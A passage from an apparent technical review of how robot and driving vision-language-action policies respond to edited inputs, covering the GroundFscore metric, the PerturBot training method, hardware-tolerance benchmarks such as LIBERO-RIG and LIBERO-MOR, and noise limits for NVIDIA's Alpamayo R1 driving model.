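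Let $o$ be the original observation, $a^*$ the expert's action there, and $\Delta a^*$ the amount by which a task-changing edit should alter that action. The spurious response $R$ and the causal sensitivity $S$ are averages over many edits:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert \pi(o_{\text{null}}) - \pi(o)\rVert}{\lVert a^*\rVert}\right], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\langle \pi(o_{\text{causal}}) - \pi(o),\ \Delta a^*\rangle}{\lVert \Delta a^*\rVert^2}\right]$$

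$R$ measures how much the action changes when it should stay the same, relative to the size of the expert's action. If a distractor shifts a 20 cm reach by 6 cm, $R$ is 0.3. $R$ is similar to action drift, which D'urso and colleagues scale differently. $S$ measures how much of the required change the policy makes. If the target moves 10 cm right and the predicted reach moves 6 cm right and 3 cm forward, $S$ is $(6 \times 10 + 3 \times 0)/10^2 = 0.6$.

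Liu and colleagues limit both averages to between 0 and 1. A good policy has a high $S$ and a high $1-R$, and they combine the two with a harmonic mean, just as the standard F-score combines precision and recall:

$$\text{GroundFscore} = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{1-R}} = \frac{2S(1-R)}{S + 1 - R}$$

With $R = 0.3$ and $S = 0.6$, this gives $0.84/1.3 \approx 0.65$. A policy that ignores the edited input has $R = 0$ and $S = 0$, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average of $S$ and $1-R$ would give it 0.5. A policy with $R = 1$ also scores 0, however well it responds to changes in the task.

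The formula is lenient in some ways. $S$ counts only movement in the required direction, so a reach that moves 10 cm right as required and 10 cm forward by mistake still receives the full score. An overshoot in one case can also offset a lack of response in another, because the limit of 1 applies only to the average. A 2 cm shift in a 20 cm reach adds only 0.1 to $R$, even if it makes the gripper miss.

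### Reference actions and shared noise

To calculate $S$, the tester has to know how the correct action changes. For each task-changing edit, Liu and colleagues use two expert recordings that start from the same state, one under the original condition and one under the edited condition. $\Delta a^*$ is the difference between the action chunks from the two recordings, each about a second long.

People don't repeat a movement exactly, so part of that difference may come from ordinary variation rather than the edit. The researchers discard edits for which $\Delta a^*$ is less than a fifth of its median size, where this variation would matter most. Recording the unedited condition twice would have shown how large the variation is, but they don't report doing so.

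π0.5 generates its actions from random noise, which adds further variation, so both predictions in a pair start from the same noise. Different noise would distort $R$ more than $S$. $R$ is based on a distance, which can't be negative, so random differences would always increase it, and even a policy that ignored every distractor would have a positive $R$. In $S$, random differences would point towards the required change about as often as away from it, so they would mostly cancel.

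### Results on a real robot

The main experiment used a two-armed robot that had to put a named object in a named container. Each scene had six objects and three containers from a pool of 100 items. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 500 demonstrations, then ran each policy once on the same 50 layouts. Two further sets of 50 trials tested for shortcuts. One set had a physical distractor near the wrist camera, and in the other a scripted grasp closed on nothing.

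| Training | Success | Picked the distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp | GroundFscore: images, instruction, robot state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42% | 68% | 82% | 0.28, 0.24, 0.19 |
| With edited wrist images | 52% | 36% | 80% | 0.51, 0.26, 0.21 |
| With detailed captions | 54% | 62% | 78% | 0.30, 0.47, 0.22 |
| With random and failed motions | 56% | 64% | 44% | 0.29, 0.27, 0.44 |
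| All three (PerturBot) | 84% | 20% | 24% | 0.62, 0.57, 0.53 |
| Wrist camera removed | 26% | 12% | 88% | 0.16, 0.30, 0.18 |

Each change to the data mainly improved the part of the score it targeted. The kind of extra data also mattered. When successful demonstrations of equal length replaced the random and failed motions, the robot still lifted after 80% of empty grasps.

PerturBot's training images and GroundFscore's visual tests both come from image editing, so a policy might raise its score by learning to ignore the traces that editing leaves. But training on edited images also cut the error rate from 68% to 36% in the distractor trials, which used real objects, so the policy had learned more than to ignore those traces.

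Removing the wrist camera shows why a stability test isn't enough. It was the best remedy when judged only by the distractor trials. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested whether the robot would choose the distractor object when instructed to, and whether it would lift an object it had properly grasped.

| Policy | Chose the object when instructed | Chose it as a distractor | Lifted a secured object | Lifted after an empty grasp |
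|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 68% | 94% | 82% |
| Wrist camera removed | 48% | 12% | 90% | 88% |
| PerturBot | 90% | 20% | 92% | 24% |

Without the wrist camera, correct selection fell from 88% to 48%. The policy avoided the distractor partly because it had become worse at picking up that object. Removing the camera didn't make the policy less responsive to the instruction, since asking for the object raised the rate at which the robot chose it by 36 points without the camera and 20 points with it. The harm from removing the camera is clearer in the lifting trials, where the policy lifted almost equally often whether its gripper was full or empty.

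PerturBot's rates differ by about 70 points in each pair, so it responded much more to the instruction and to the result of the grasp. Liu and colleagues don't report what the robot did when it didn't lift. Since the training data contain no recoveries, the robot may simply have stopped.

The instruction part of GroundFscore does not test for noun lock-in, which shows up when the verb changes. Its task-changing edit names a different object instead, and this task has only one operation. A policy that always grasps whatever the instruction names could score well and still grasp the bowl when told to push it.

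Liu and colleagues separately tested instructions with changed verbs in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator, using five pairs of tasks such as pressing a stapler and moving it. The fine-tuned policy did the familiar action in 52% of trials and the requested one in 36%. PerturBot did the familiar action in 19% and the requested one in 71%. Without the detailed captions, PerturBot did the familiar action in 43% of trials, so the captions probably account for most of the improvement.

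### Instructions that a policy can do without

Other researchers have also found that they need both kinds of test. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, paired a paraphrase test with a wrong-instruction test. They gave policies the instruction for another LIBERO task but still checked whether the robot completed the original one. If a policy succeeds at a rate $p$ with the correct instruction and $w$ with the wrong one, the share of its success that depends on the instruction is

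$$\frac{p - w}{p}$$

For OpenVLA-OFT, this share was 2% on the object suite and 100% on the goal suite. Paraphrases significantly lowered its success rate only on the goal suite, by 10.4 points. The model needed the instruction on that suite but still handled most paraphrases. For the original OpenVLA, the share was at least 97% on every suite, and paraphrases lowered its success rate by 15.6 to 38.0 points.

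Li and colleagues then trained OpenVLA further on paraphrased instructions. On the spatial suite, its success rate with paraphrased instructions rose from 47.6% to 83.6%, while its success rate with the wrong instruction barely changed (2.4% to 2.8%). The policy had become more stable without relying less on the instruction, which the paraphrase test alone could not have shown.

The wrong-instruction test doesn't show whether a robot that fails at the original task is doing the new one or is just confused. GroundFscore avoids this problem because $S$ depends on the direction of the change. But GroundFscore depends just as much on valid edits, which are hard to guarantee even for text. One of the researchers judged that 78 of their 240 paraphrases changed the task, although a language model had approved them all. Excluding those 78 didn't materially change the results.

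### More demonstrations of the same kind

To test whether more data would remove the shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained policies on 125 to 1,000 demonstrations, keeping the number of training steps the same.

| Demonstrations | Fine-tuning: success | Fine-tuning: mean GroundFscore | PerturBot: success | PerturBot: mean GroundFscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30% | 0.21 | 48% | 0.36 |
| 250 | 36% | 0.23 | 66% | 0.47 |
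| 500 | 42% | 0.24 | 84% | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 48% | 0.25 | 96% | 0.66 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, eight times more demonstrations raised success from 30% to 48%, but GroundFscore rose only from 0.21 to 0.25. The robot still picked the distractor in 66% of trials, down from 74%, and lifted after 80% of empty grasps, down from 86%.

The information argument predicts this, because the extra demonstrations came from the same set-up and were all successful. More data can still help, as in Xing and colleagues' camera experiments, where demonstrations of a third object filmed from both cameras greatly reduced the shortcut.

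PerturBot with 125 demonstrations matched ordinary fine-tuning with 1,000, but this comparison leaves out the work of producing the edited images, detailed captions, and recordings of random and failed motions that PerturBot also needs.

Cowling's diffusion policies also show that the kind of data can matter more than the amount. They often failed to move the arm at all. The demonstrations began with a short idle period, so a policy could learn that an arm at rest stays at rest. Removing the idle period raised success from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, even though the policies' error on held-out demonstrations, if anything, got slightly worse.

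### Predicting failures without running the robot

GroundFscore would save a lot of robot time if it could predict the results of the shortcut trials. Liu and colleagues compared it with those results for 36 policies, trained under 12 conditions with three random seeds each. A correlation of 1 would mean the measure ranked the policies perfectly, from most shortcut failures to fewest.

| Measure | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
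|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.31 | −0.06 to 0.60 |
| Responsiveness alone ($S$) | 0.38 | 0.02 to 0.65 |
| Stability alone ($1-R$) | 0.44 | 0.09 to 0.69 |
| GroundFscore | 0.72 | 0.49 to 0.86 |

Combining stability and responsiveness clearly worked better than using either alone. Ranking the policies by stability alone also placed the one without a wrist camera above the ordinary fine-tuned one, which is the error GroundFscore is meant to prevent.

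GroundFscore's advantage over task success is less certain. The main results list success, GroundFscore and both failure rates for all 12 conditions. As a rough check, ranking the conditions by their average failure rate gives a correlation of about 0.72 for GroundFscore, as reported, but about 0.68 for task success. Chance variation in 50 rollouts would lower the correlation for individual policies somewhat, but probably not to the reported 0.31. Liu and colleagues don't list the results for each seed, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

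Leaving out the policy without a wrist camera raises both correlations above 0.9. That policy has the lowest GroundFscore of all, but its average failure rate on the shortcut trials is only moderate because it rarely picks the distractor. The shortcut trials are therefore an imperfect standard for judging the score, since being unable to use an input can lower a policy's failure rate on them too.

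The 36 policies are also not independent tests. Eight of the 12 conditions are combinations of PerturBot's components, including one with no components, and adding components generally raised the score and lowered the failure rates. A score can therefore correlate strongly with failure rates just by tracking how a policy was trained.

This can be misleading, as it was in Cowling's data. For the policy ACT, error on held-out demonstrations had a correlation of −0.88 with success on the robot, which makes the error look like an excellent predictor. But the number of training demonstrations alone would have produced a correlation of about −0.89, and among policies trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict which would do better. Liu and colleagues don't report the equivalent check for GroundFscore, which would compare seeds within each condition. With three seeds per condition,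 it would be a weak check.

### What other offline scores add

Several recent scores predict ordinary success better than average error does, mainly by giving more weight to the errors that matter. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to find the important parts of each recording, such as the grasp, and counts only the errors there. It also allows for small differences in timing. Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation with success was −0.61 for average error and −0.87 for the new measure. When only the amount of training data varied, average error ranked the policies almost backwards (0.90), while the new measure ranked them mostly correctly (−0.70).

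*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) treats a deviation as harmless if successful recordings differ by a similar amount in similar situations. Larger deviations lower a running product, so a serious early error also reduces the credit for everything after it. In one simulated test, Kim, Nah and Lee added noise either throughout a task or only at critical moments, such as lining up a lid with its box. The average error was almost identical, but noise throughout the task lowered success by 4 points and the RACE score by 1.4%, while noise at critical moments lowered success by 40 points and the score by 52.7%.

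They also compared RACE with 1,800 rollouts on a real arm, using two kinds of policy and three tasks for each. RACE ranked saved versions of a policy better than the alternatives did. But the ranking is only relative, and Kim and colleagues say the chosen version still needs testing on the robot.

Neither method edits the policy's input, so both would miss a shortcut that also works in the held-out recordings. Their scores can help choose a policy for familiar conditions, but they can't replace GroundFscore as a test for shortcuts. GroundFscore could still use their weighting. It averages over 100 observations without giving more weight to the moments that matter most, so an error during a grasp can count no more than an error of the same size while the arm is moving freely.

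Those 100 observations all come from one task on one robot, and every policy compared is a version of π0.5. This seriously limits the result, because Gerigk and colleagues found that models trained on the same data can differ greatly in how often they take shortcuts. Offline measures can also fail to transfer between families of policies. Abbas and colleagues found five that correlated with success at −0.70 to −0.80, about as strongly as GroundFscore, but only within one family.

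Liu and colleagues designed both the training method and the score that favours it, so a test by another group on other models would be more informative than another result from them. They describe GroundFscore as "a diagnostic, not a certificate of task competence", and they don't specify what score would count as safe. PerturBot scored highest in the main experiment, but its robot still picked the distractor in one in five trials and lifted after almost a quarter of empty grasps.

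## How large a change a policy tolerates: hardware settings and driving conditions

A policy's response to an edit can depend on the edit's size. For example, a robot may work normally after its camera is knocked by 2° but fail after 15°. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such limits by changing eleven hardware settings of LIBERO's simulated robot in steps, while keeping the tasks, objects and instructions the same.

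### Eleven settings at five levels

The settings include camera position, the rate and strength of the motor commands, the arm's location and the size of the gripper's pads. Each has five levels. For example, the main camera turns by 2° at level 1 and 25° at level 5. Ten settings apply to all four groups of LIBERO tasks and table height applies to two, which gives 210 conditions. Cui and colleagues tested nine policies, with 500 rollouts per condition. One policy covers only the long tasks, so the results table pools the other eight.

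| Level | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.2% | 91.3% to 94.8% |
| 1 | 91.4% | 89.7% to 92.9% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 82.2% to 86.5% |
| 3 | 76.7% | 74.2% to 78.9% |
| 4 | 59.1% | 56.3% to 61.7% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 48.1% to 53.6% |

The intervals come from resampling whole tasks. Treating every rollout as independent would have made the level 3 interval about twelve times narrower.

The averages combine settings with very different success rates. At level 3, success was 44.8% with the main camera in a new position but 93.1% with noise in the arm's reported pose.

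A severe change might also make a task impossible, so Cui and colleagues checked for this. In about 5% of the rollouts with a changed camera, an object the task needed never came into that camera's view, which is too few to explain the drops in success. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 23% of goal-suite rollouts at the fourth level of camera-position change, although the needed objects were visible in all of them.

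### Faults that the camera does not show

Some hardware faults do not directly change the camera image. If the robot's calibration is off by 25°, every command moves the arm 25° away from the intended direction, so a 10 cm reach ends about 4 cm to one side. The first image of the rollout is the same as it would be without the fault, and later images differ only because the arm has moved to a different place.

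LIBERO-RIG compares OpenVLA-OFT with OFT-Plus, a version of the same model trained on LIBERO-Plus's altered scenes. The table shows average success across the five levels.

| Change | Visible in an image | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main camera turns | Yes | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Main camera moves | Yes | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Wrist camera shifts | Yes | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Robot's base moves | Yes | 58.9% | 60.8% |
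| Commands rotate | No | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Control rate changes | No | 66.1% | 65.3% |

Training on altered images teaches a policy to keep the same action when the image changes, but a calibration fault requires a different command for the same image. When Cui and colleagues rotated the recorded human commands to cancel the fault, replays succeeded about as often as usual, so the tasks were still possible. However, the policy cannot infer that correction from the first image. An offline test would miss the problem because the stored input and the predicted action would both stay the same.

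Invisibility is only part of the explanation. OFT-Plus also gained little or nothing when the wrist camera shifted or the base moved, although both changes are visible. Its training had varied the main camera but not the wrist camera or the base. The results fit the simpler rule that this kind of training helps only with the changes it includes.

The form of the action seems to matter too. X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach, whereas most of the other policies output a step from the current position. It succeeded in 96.8% of rollouts with rotated commands, close to its normal 97.6%, probably because each new command aims at the same place and reduces the remaining error. It did much worse than OpenVLA-OFT when the main camera moved (29.5%). X-VLA was also trained on different data from the others, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of its action format.

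Pooled success was 15.3% when the control rate was lowered from the usual 20 commands per second to five. At 20 commands per second, the arm completes only about 17% of a requested movement before the next command arrives, so the policies learn to request larger movements than they need. At five, the arm completes about 64% and overshoots. In one replayed example, the hand travelled 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm.

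OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose from about 10% of normal to only 21% when it had four times as long to finish, but to 80% when it received new images as often as usual.

### Turning levels into limits

A tolerance limit is the largest change a policy can handle. Cui and colleagues define it as the last level with at least 80% success before the first failure.

| Policy | Main camera turns | Main camera moves | Commands rotate | Base moves |
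|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 15° | 10° | 10° | 5 cm |
| OFT-Plus | 15° | 20° | 5° | 2 cm |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5° | 10° | 5° | 2 cm |
| X-VLA | 2° | below 5° | at least 25° | 10 cm |

(The base also rotates as it moves, by 10° at the 5 cm level.)

These limits depend on the pass mark and on which levels were tested. Raising the pass mark from 80% to 90% of a policy's own normal success lowers π0.5's limit for the base from 5 cm to 2 cm, and its limit for rotated commands from 10° to 5°. The next level tested after 5 cm was 10 cm, so π0.5's limit for the base at the 80% mark could be anywhere between the two.

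The levels have no common scale. Level 3 means a 10° turn for the camera and a 4 cm change for table height, and nobody has shown that these are equally severe or equally likely in a workplace. Cui and colleagues say that even their mildest levels don't represent measured drift. The 76.7% therefore applies to their chosen mixture of changes, and a benchmark with smaller steps would have given a higher figure.

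### When a higher level is easier

A limit also makes sense only if larger changes are harder for the policy. This isn't true of the control rates, since level 4 is five commands per second and level 5 is 100, which most policies handle better. It is mostly true of the other settings. Cui and colleagues calculated the correlation between level and success for each combination of policy, task group and setting, and it was negative in 287 of the 292 cases where success varied.

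Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a clear exception in *LIBERO-MOR*. They tested seven policies under 22 kinds of change, each at three levels, with 200 rollouts per level. One kind adds one, three or five irrelevant objects to the scene.

| Policy | None added | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0% | 72.0% | 78.5% | 81.5% |
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 75.5% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 88.0% |
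| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 64.5% | 61.0% | 64.0% |

GR00T's rise of 9.5 points could partly be chance, but π0.5's rise of 17.5 points is too large for that. The number of objects may be a poor measure of difficulty. One bottle beside the target could be more confusing than five at the edge of the table, and the levels don't control for the objects' distance from the target or resemblance to it. Chen and colleagues also suggest that a change may sometimes help by accident.

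If passing requires 80% success, GR00T fails with one or three distractor objects but passes with five. A tester who tried only five would wrongly report that GR00T tolerates up to five. LIBERO-RIG's rule avoids this error by stopping at the first failure, but only if someone tests the milder levels.

LIBERO-MOR has a second problem with its mild levels. π0.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5% when the images had slight JPEG compression (quality 90), to 74.0% with 1% image noise, and to 76.0% with errors of about half a degree in its joint readings. Three such small and unrelated changes are unlikely to each lower success by over 20 points, so something else may have differed between the unchanged and changed rollouts. For example, a shorter time limit that made the ten long tasks fail would lower success by about 25 points, although Chen and colleagues report the same limit throughout.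 Until someone finds the cause, these results can't show how large a change a policy tolerates. The cause might also explain part of the distractor results.

The two benchmarks' results also differ for noise in the hand's reported pose. With 5 cm of noise, π0.5 did almost as well as without it in LIBERO-RIG, but had only 31.0% success in LIBERO-MOR. The rotation noise was larger in LIBERO-MOR (15° against 8°), but π0.5 still scored 70.5% there when zeros replaced all its readings of its own state. The noise in LIBERO-MOR may therefore have reached more than the policy's input, in which case the two benchmarks tested different faults. Cui and colleagues added noise outside the policy's input, to the motor controller's own estimate of the pose, and 2 cm of it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success from 96% to 47%.

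### Limits for a driving model

Car makers need limits of this kind to argue that their systems are safe. ISO 21448 is an international standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) of road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system can't cope with the situation, such as when a working camera misses a car in fog. The safety argument depends on the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. These might include road types, speeds, weather and the amount of camera noise.

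Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tried to derive the noise entry from tests of Alpamayo R1, a driving VLA developed by their employer, NVIDIA. They point out that automotive safety standards don't yet cover VLAs, so they use ISO 21448 as the closest available guide.

Alpamayo R1 takes images from four cameras and a short record of the car's motion. It writes an explanation, such as "slow down because the lead vehicle is braking", and predicts the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points.

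Whether Alpamayo is imitation-learned depends on the version. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, describes supervised training on recorded driving and written explanations, followed by reinforcement learning. The released ten-billion-parameter model was not trained with reinforcement learning, and the study describes its model as the open one of that size. The study's model therefore appears to be imitation-learned, from 80,000 hours of driving according to NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo 1* (2025). Its successor, version 1.5, did receive reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), so any limits found for the first version would need retesting. The same page describes these models as teachers for smaller models that run in cars, not as on-board systems.

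Priyadershi and Frtunikj made eight changes to each of 1,996 recorded clips, for 15,968 pairs of clip and change. Four added increasing amounts of random noise to the images, two altered the brightness and two simulated fog. They measured the average distance between the predicted path and the one the human driver took. If $E_s(\sigma)$ is the mean error in scenario $s$ with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the limit is

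$$\sigma^*(s) = \max\{\sigma : E_s(\sigma) < 1.15\,E_s(0)\}$$

so noise may raise the error by up to 15%.

| Scenario | Clips | Error without noise | Noise limit | 95% interval | Share of large path changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right | 7 | 1.94 m | 30 | 30 to 70 | 13.6% |
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 50 | 10 to 70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 50 | 30 to 70 | 3.0% |
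| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 70 | 30 to 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 m | 70 | 50 to 70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 70 | 50 to 70 | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 70 | 50 to 70 | 8.8% |

The limit for all the clips together is 50. Four scenarios pass at 70, the highest level tested, so a single limit of 50 would be stricter than they need. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call this the "conservative-aggregate gap". The average could also be too lenient for a scenario that needs precision. The result for nudging around an obstacle suggests this, but it comes from only seven clips.

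### How firm the gap is

Different limits for different scenarios are plausible, but these data are only weak evidence for them. Every interval in the table includes both 50 and 70. At the highest noise level, the mean error in the classified clips was 2.214 m, 5 mm over the budget of 2.209 m. Without that excess, the overall limit would have been 70 and the gap would have disappeared.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that the gap persists if the budget is 10% or 20%. By their own averages, however, the clips as a whole are within the 20% budget at 70, the highest value tested, so no scenario can have a higher limit.

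A percentage budget also allows larger increases in error where the model was already less accurate. It allows an extra 0.37 m at stop signals but only 0.26 m when following a vehicle. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), an earlier paper on the same pairs, reports increases of up to 0.36 m at stop signals and 0.34 m when following a vehicle. The maximum increase was slightly larger at stop signals, yet they received the looser limit.

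The formula has the same problem as the distractor results. It sets the limit at the highest noise level that passes, even if a lower one fails. Elsewhere, the paper defines the limit as the point where the error first exceeds the budget. The two definitions agree only if the error never falls as noise increases. A safety limit should use the second definition.

The last column of the table is better supported. Priyadershi and Frtunikj took the pairs in which the written explanation changed and sorted them into six bands by how far the predicted path moved. The column shows the share in the top two bands. The share for stop signals is about four times that for lane keeping, probably because a wrong decision there means driving on instead of stopping. The researchers therefore propose two entries per scenario, a noise limit and a limit on this share. But the share pools all eight changes,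 including fog and darkness, so it doesn't show how the model fails within its noise limit. It also doesn't count collisions, which the study could not observe.

### Changed explanations and changed paths

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj asked whether a changed explanation could warn of an unreliable path, counting even one different word as a change. The explanation changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 pairs. In those pairs the predicted path moved by 21.8 m on average, compared with 4.1 m when the explanation stayed the same.

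These figures compare the model's two predictions with each other, so they are not errors against the correct path. They can't be average distances between the two paths either. The mean error was 2.00 m with normal images and at most 2.30 m with any of the changes, so the average distance between the two predictions can't exceed 4.30 m. Over all pairs, however, the reported movement averages about 10 m. The formula in the paper appears to combine the distances at all 64 points into one number:

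$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{64} d_i^2} = 8\,d_{\text{rms}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance at point $i$ and $d_{\text{rms}}$ is the root mean square of these distances, a kind of average. On this reading, 21.8 m corresponds to about 2.7 m per point, and 4.1 m to about 0.5 m. The ratio is still about five. But the paper's remark that a 5 m deviation could take a car across several lanes is too strong, because 5 m would be about 0.6 m per point.

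Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link as a correlation. One possible cause is the random numbers the model uses to generate text and paths. The researchers started both runs of each pair from the same seed, but if the program draws the path's numbers after the text's, a longer or shorter explanation would change the path's numbers. The path could then move without any further effect from the image. Repeating the unchanged clips with different seeds would show how much the text and path vary anyway, but the paper doesn't report this check.

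The explanation was a more reliable warning signal under mild noise, when a warning was least needed, than under heavy noise. Among cases where the path moved by more than 5 m, the explanation changed in 79% with the mildest noise and 63% with the heaviest. In dark images, 39% of explanations changed, although the mean error rose by only 0.05 m. A car on the road would also have no clean image to compare with. All the tests were offline, and NVIDIA itself says that offline evaluation is no longer sufficient for models of this kind.

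### Tolerance and shortcuts

All four studies measure tolerance, but none shows that a policy relies on a shortcut. Unlike the swapped-camera tests, neither robot benchmark puts a familiar cue in conflict with the correct task. Moving the robot's base also changes the movement the task requires. Noise and fog obscure information in the driving model's input without adding a misleading cue. Real fog would call for slower driving, so a path that differs from the one driven in clear weather isn't necessarily wrong.

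One result in LIBERO-MOR looks more like a shortcut. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success to 0.5%, even though the original instruction was still there. If the robot had carried out the added clause, that would be evidence about how it uses language. But Chen and colleagues recorded only success, and the same model completes most object-suite tasks with no instruction at all. A problem with the format of the text is at least as likely an explanation.

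A policy can also tolerate large changes to an input because it doesn't use that input. Two policies in LIBERO-RIG, NORA and MolmoAct, were unaffected by noise in the reported pose because they never receive the pose. Alpamayo R1 receives a record of its own past motion, which *Lost in Fog* left unchanged in every test. The paper suggests that this record helps keep the path steady when the images are dark. A model that mostly continued its past motion would tolerate almost any amount of camera noise, and it would have the copycat problem. Alpamayo R1's error is 2.00 m, compared with 6.32 m for a prediction of constant speed in a straight line, so it uses more than its current speed. Measuring how much it relies on past motion would require changing that record while keeping the images the same.

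## What the cases have in common and what else could explain a failure

Each of the eight cases compares a policy's behaviour with and without a change to part of its input or surroundings. The last column of the table gives the strongest conclusion the evidence supports.

| Case | Factor changed | Does the correct action change? | Test | Measure | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
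| Observation history | Past images, or the goal after the same past | Usually not for past images; yes for a new goal | Offline and rollouts, mostly simulated | "Drive" decisions that become "stop"; goals reached | Some driving policies repeat their past motion |
| Camera viewpoint (Xing and colleagues) | Which familiar view goes with which instruction | No, the instruction still decides | Rollouts, simulated and real | Success; attempts at the task paired with the view | After training on paired data, policies chose the task by the view |
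| LIBERO-Plus (Fei and colleagues) | Seven kinds of change | Only for a moved target or a new starting pose | Simulated rollouts, with a small real test | Success | Camera and starting pose do most harm; OpenVLA-OFT ignored instructions on one suite |
| LIBERO-PRO (Zhou and colleagues) | Position, appearance, wording, task, surroundings | For position and task | Simulated rollouts | Success | Moved targets cause most failures; later gripper records point to remembered locations |
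| LIBERO-CF (Fang and colleagues) | Instruction, in a familiar scene | Yes | Rollouts, simulated and real | Contact and success, for the new task and the old | The scene often outweighs the instruction |
| Action drift (D'urso and colleagues) | Lighting, background, distractors, surface | No | Offline, checked against simulated rollouts | Change in predicted action | Which irrelevant changes disturb a given policy most |
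| PerturBot (Liu and colleagues) | Images, instruction, robot state | Tested both ways | Offline, checked against real rollouts | GroundFscore | Different training data made π0.5 rely less on three shortcuts |
| Hardware and driving conditions (Cui and colleagues; Priyadershi and Frtunikj) | Robot settings; image noise, brightness and fog | For some settings, such as calibration | Simulated rollouts; offline for driving | Success or path error at each level | How large a change a policy tolerates, but not why it fails |

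Shortcuts are easiest to identify in the cases that recorded what the robot did when it failed. Knowing that the robot reached for the old task's object rules out considerably more explanations than knowing only that its success rate was zero.

### Five explanations for a failure

A robot that fails after an edit may be following a shortcut. It may also lack practice at the new movement, misread an unfamiliar image, react to a flaw in the edit, or lack information it needs. Several of these causes can apply at once, and each needs a different control.

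A shortcut should lead to a particular wrong action, so the control is to make the suspected cue and the instruction point to different objects. Fang and colleagues plotted where π0.5 grasped in 50 trials. With the trained instruction, the grasps clustered around the usual object. With a new instruction, some grasps were around the requested object and others were around the usual one. With no instruction, most were around the usual object. A policy that only had trouble grasping accurately would have scattered its grasps around the requested object.

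To test whether a failure is due to an unpractised movement, experimenters can change the task but keep the movement the same. Fang and colleagues put cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, which can all be grasped the same way, in front of a real arm. π0.5 had seen 20 demonstrations with one can and only one with each of the others. It sometimes chose the wrong can, which a lack of grasping skill can't explain. In another scene, the robot had to pick up a cube that was absent from its fine-tuning data. It succeeded in half of its attempts, and in four of the five failures it reverted to familiar behaviour.

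Xing and colleagues recombined familiar views and tasks, so an unfamiliar image can't explain a failure in their test. Most of LIBERO-CF also rules out this explanation, because it keeps the training layouts and changes only the instruction.

Edited images may contain traces that a policy reacts to. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by using physical objects in their distractor trials and by keeping the training distractors out of the offline test. An easier control would be a sham edit, in which the tester runs an image through the same editing software without adding anything. If the predicted action still changes, the software is responsible. A sham edit could also have exposed the stray text in LIBERO-Plus, because a "camera change" of zero degrees would still have altered the instruction.

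Missing information is harder to rule out. Cui and colleagues verified that every condition in LIBERO-RIG could be solved, either by a controller that had information about the fault or by at least one of the tested policies. If a controller succeeds using the information that commands are rotated by 25°, this shows that the arm can still do the task, but the policy doesn't have that information. Success by another policy with the same inputs is better evidence that the inputs contain enough information.

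These controls can change how a result should be interpreted. Zhou and colleagues describe a policy that could put the bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but consistently failed when one instruction asked for both. They conclude that the policy doesn't understand how the steps fit together. But after the first step, the arm is no longer in its usual starting pose and the bowl is on the stove, and no demonstration of turning on the stove began with either condition. In LIBERO-Plus, changing only the starting pose lowered the policies' scores by an average of 60 points. The missing control is to give the simple instruction, "turn on the stove", in the state that the first step leaves behind. If the policy fails there too, its failure on the combined instruction is weak evidence about whether it understands sequences.

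### Why some policies ignore distractors

Added objects barely affected five of the policies in LIBERO-Plus, but distractors caused many failures in the CSIRO and PerturBot experiments. The three studies differ in several ways.

| | LIBERO-Plus | CSIRO | PerturBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | Random, from 416 kinds of object | Near the target, at four levels of closeness | Near the wrist camera, off the arm's path |
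| Cameras | Outside camera, plus a wrist camera for some policies | Images of the simulated scene | One head camera and two wrist cameras |
| Training data | LIBERO demonstrations, often after training on large robot datasets | 50 or 200 demonstrations of one task in clean scenes | 500 demonstrations with varied layouts, starting from pretrained π0.5 |
| Measure | Task success | Task success and action drift | How often the robot picked the distractor |
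| Result | Slightly lower success for five policies | Success fell from 0.96 to 0.33 on one task and from 0.90 to zero on the other | Picked in 68% of trials after ordinary fine-tuning |

The difference most likely arose because the LIBERO-Plus policies had less need to look for the target. The same five policies did much worse when the target moved. If a policy reaches for a remembered location, an extra object elsewhere on the table won't affect it. Fei and colleagues' own moved-target results therefore cast doubt on their interpretation, which is that the policies tolerated extra objects because they had learned to focus on the target.

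Layouts in PerturBot's task rarely repeated, so memory was of little use and the policy had to find the target in its images. It could therefore mistake a prominent object for the target. This error also requires a wrist camera, which WorldVLA, one of the five tolerant policies, lacks. An object near the wrist could not have misled it in the same way.

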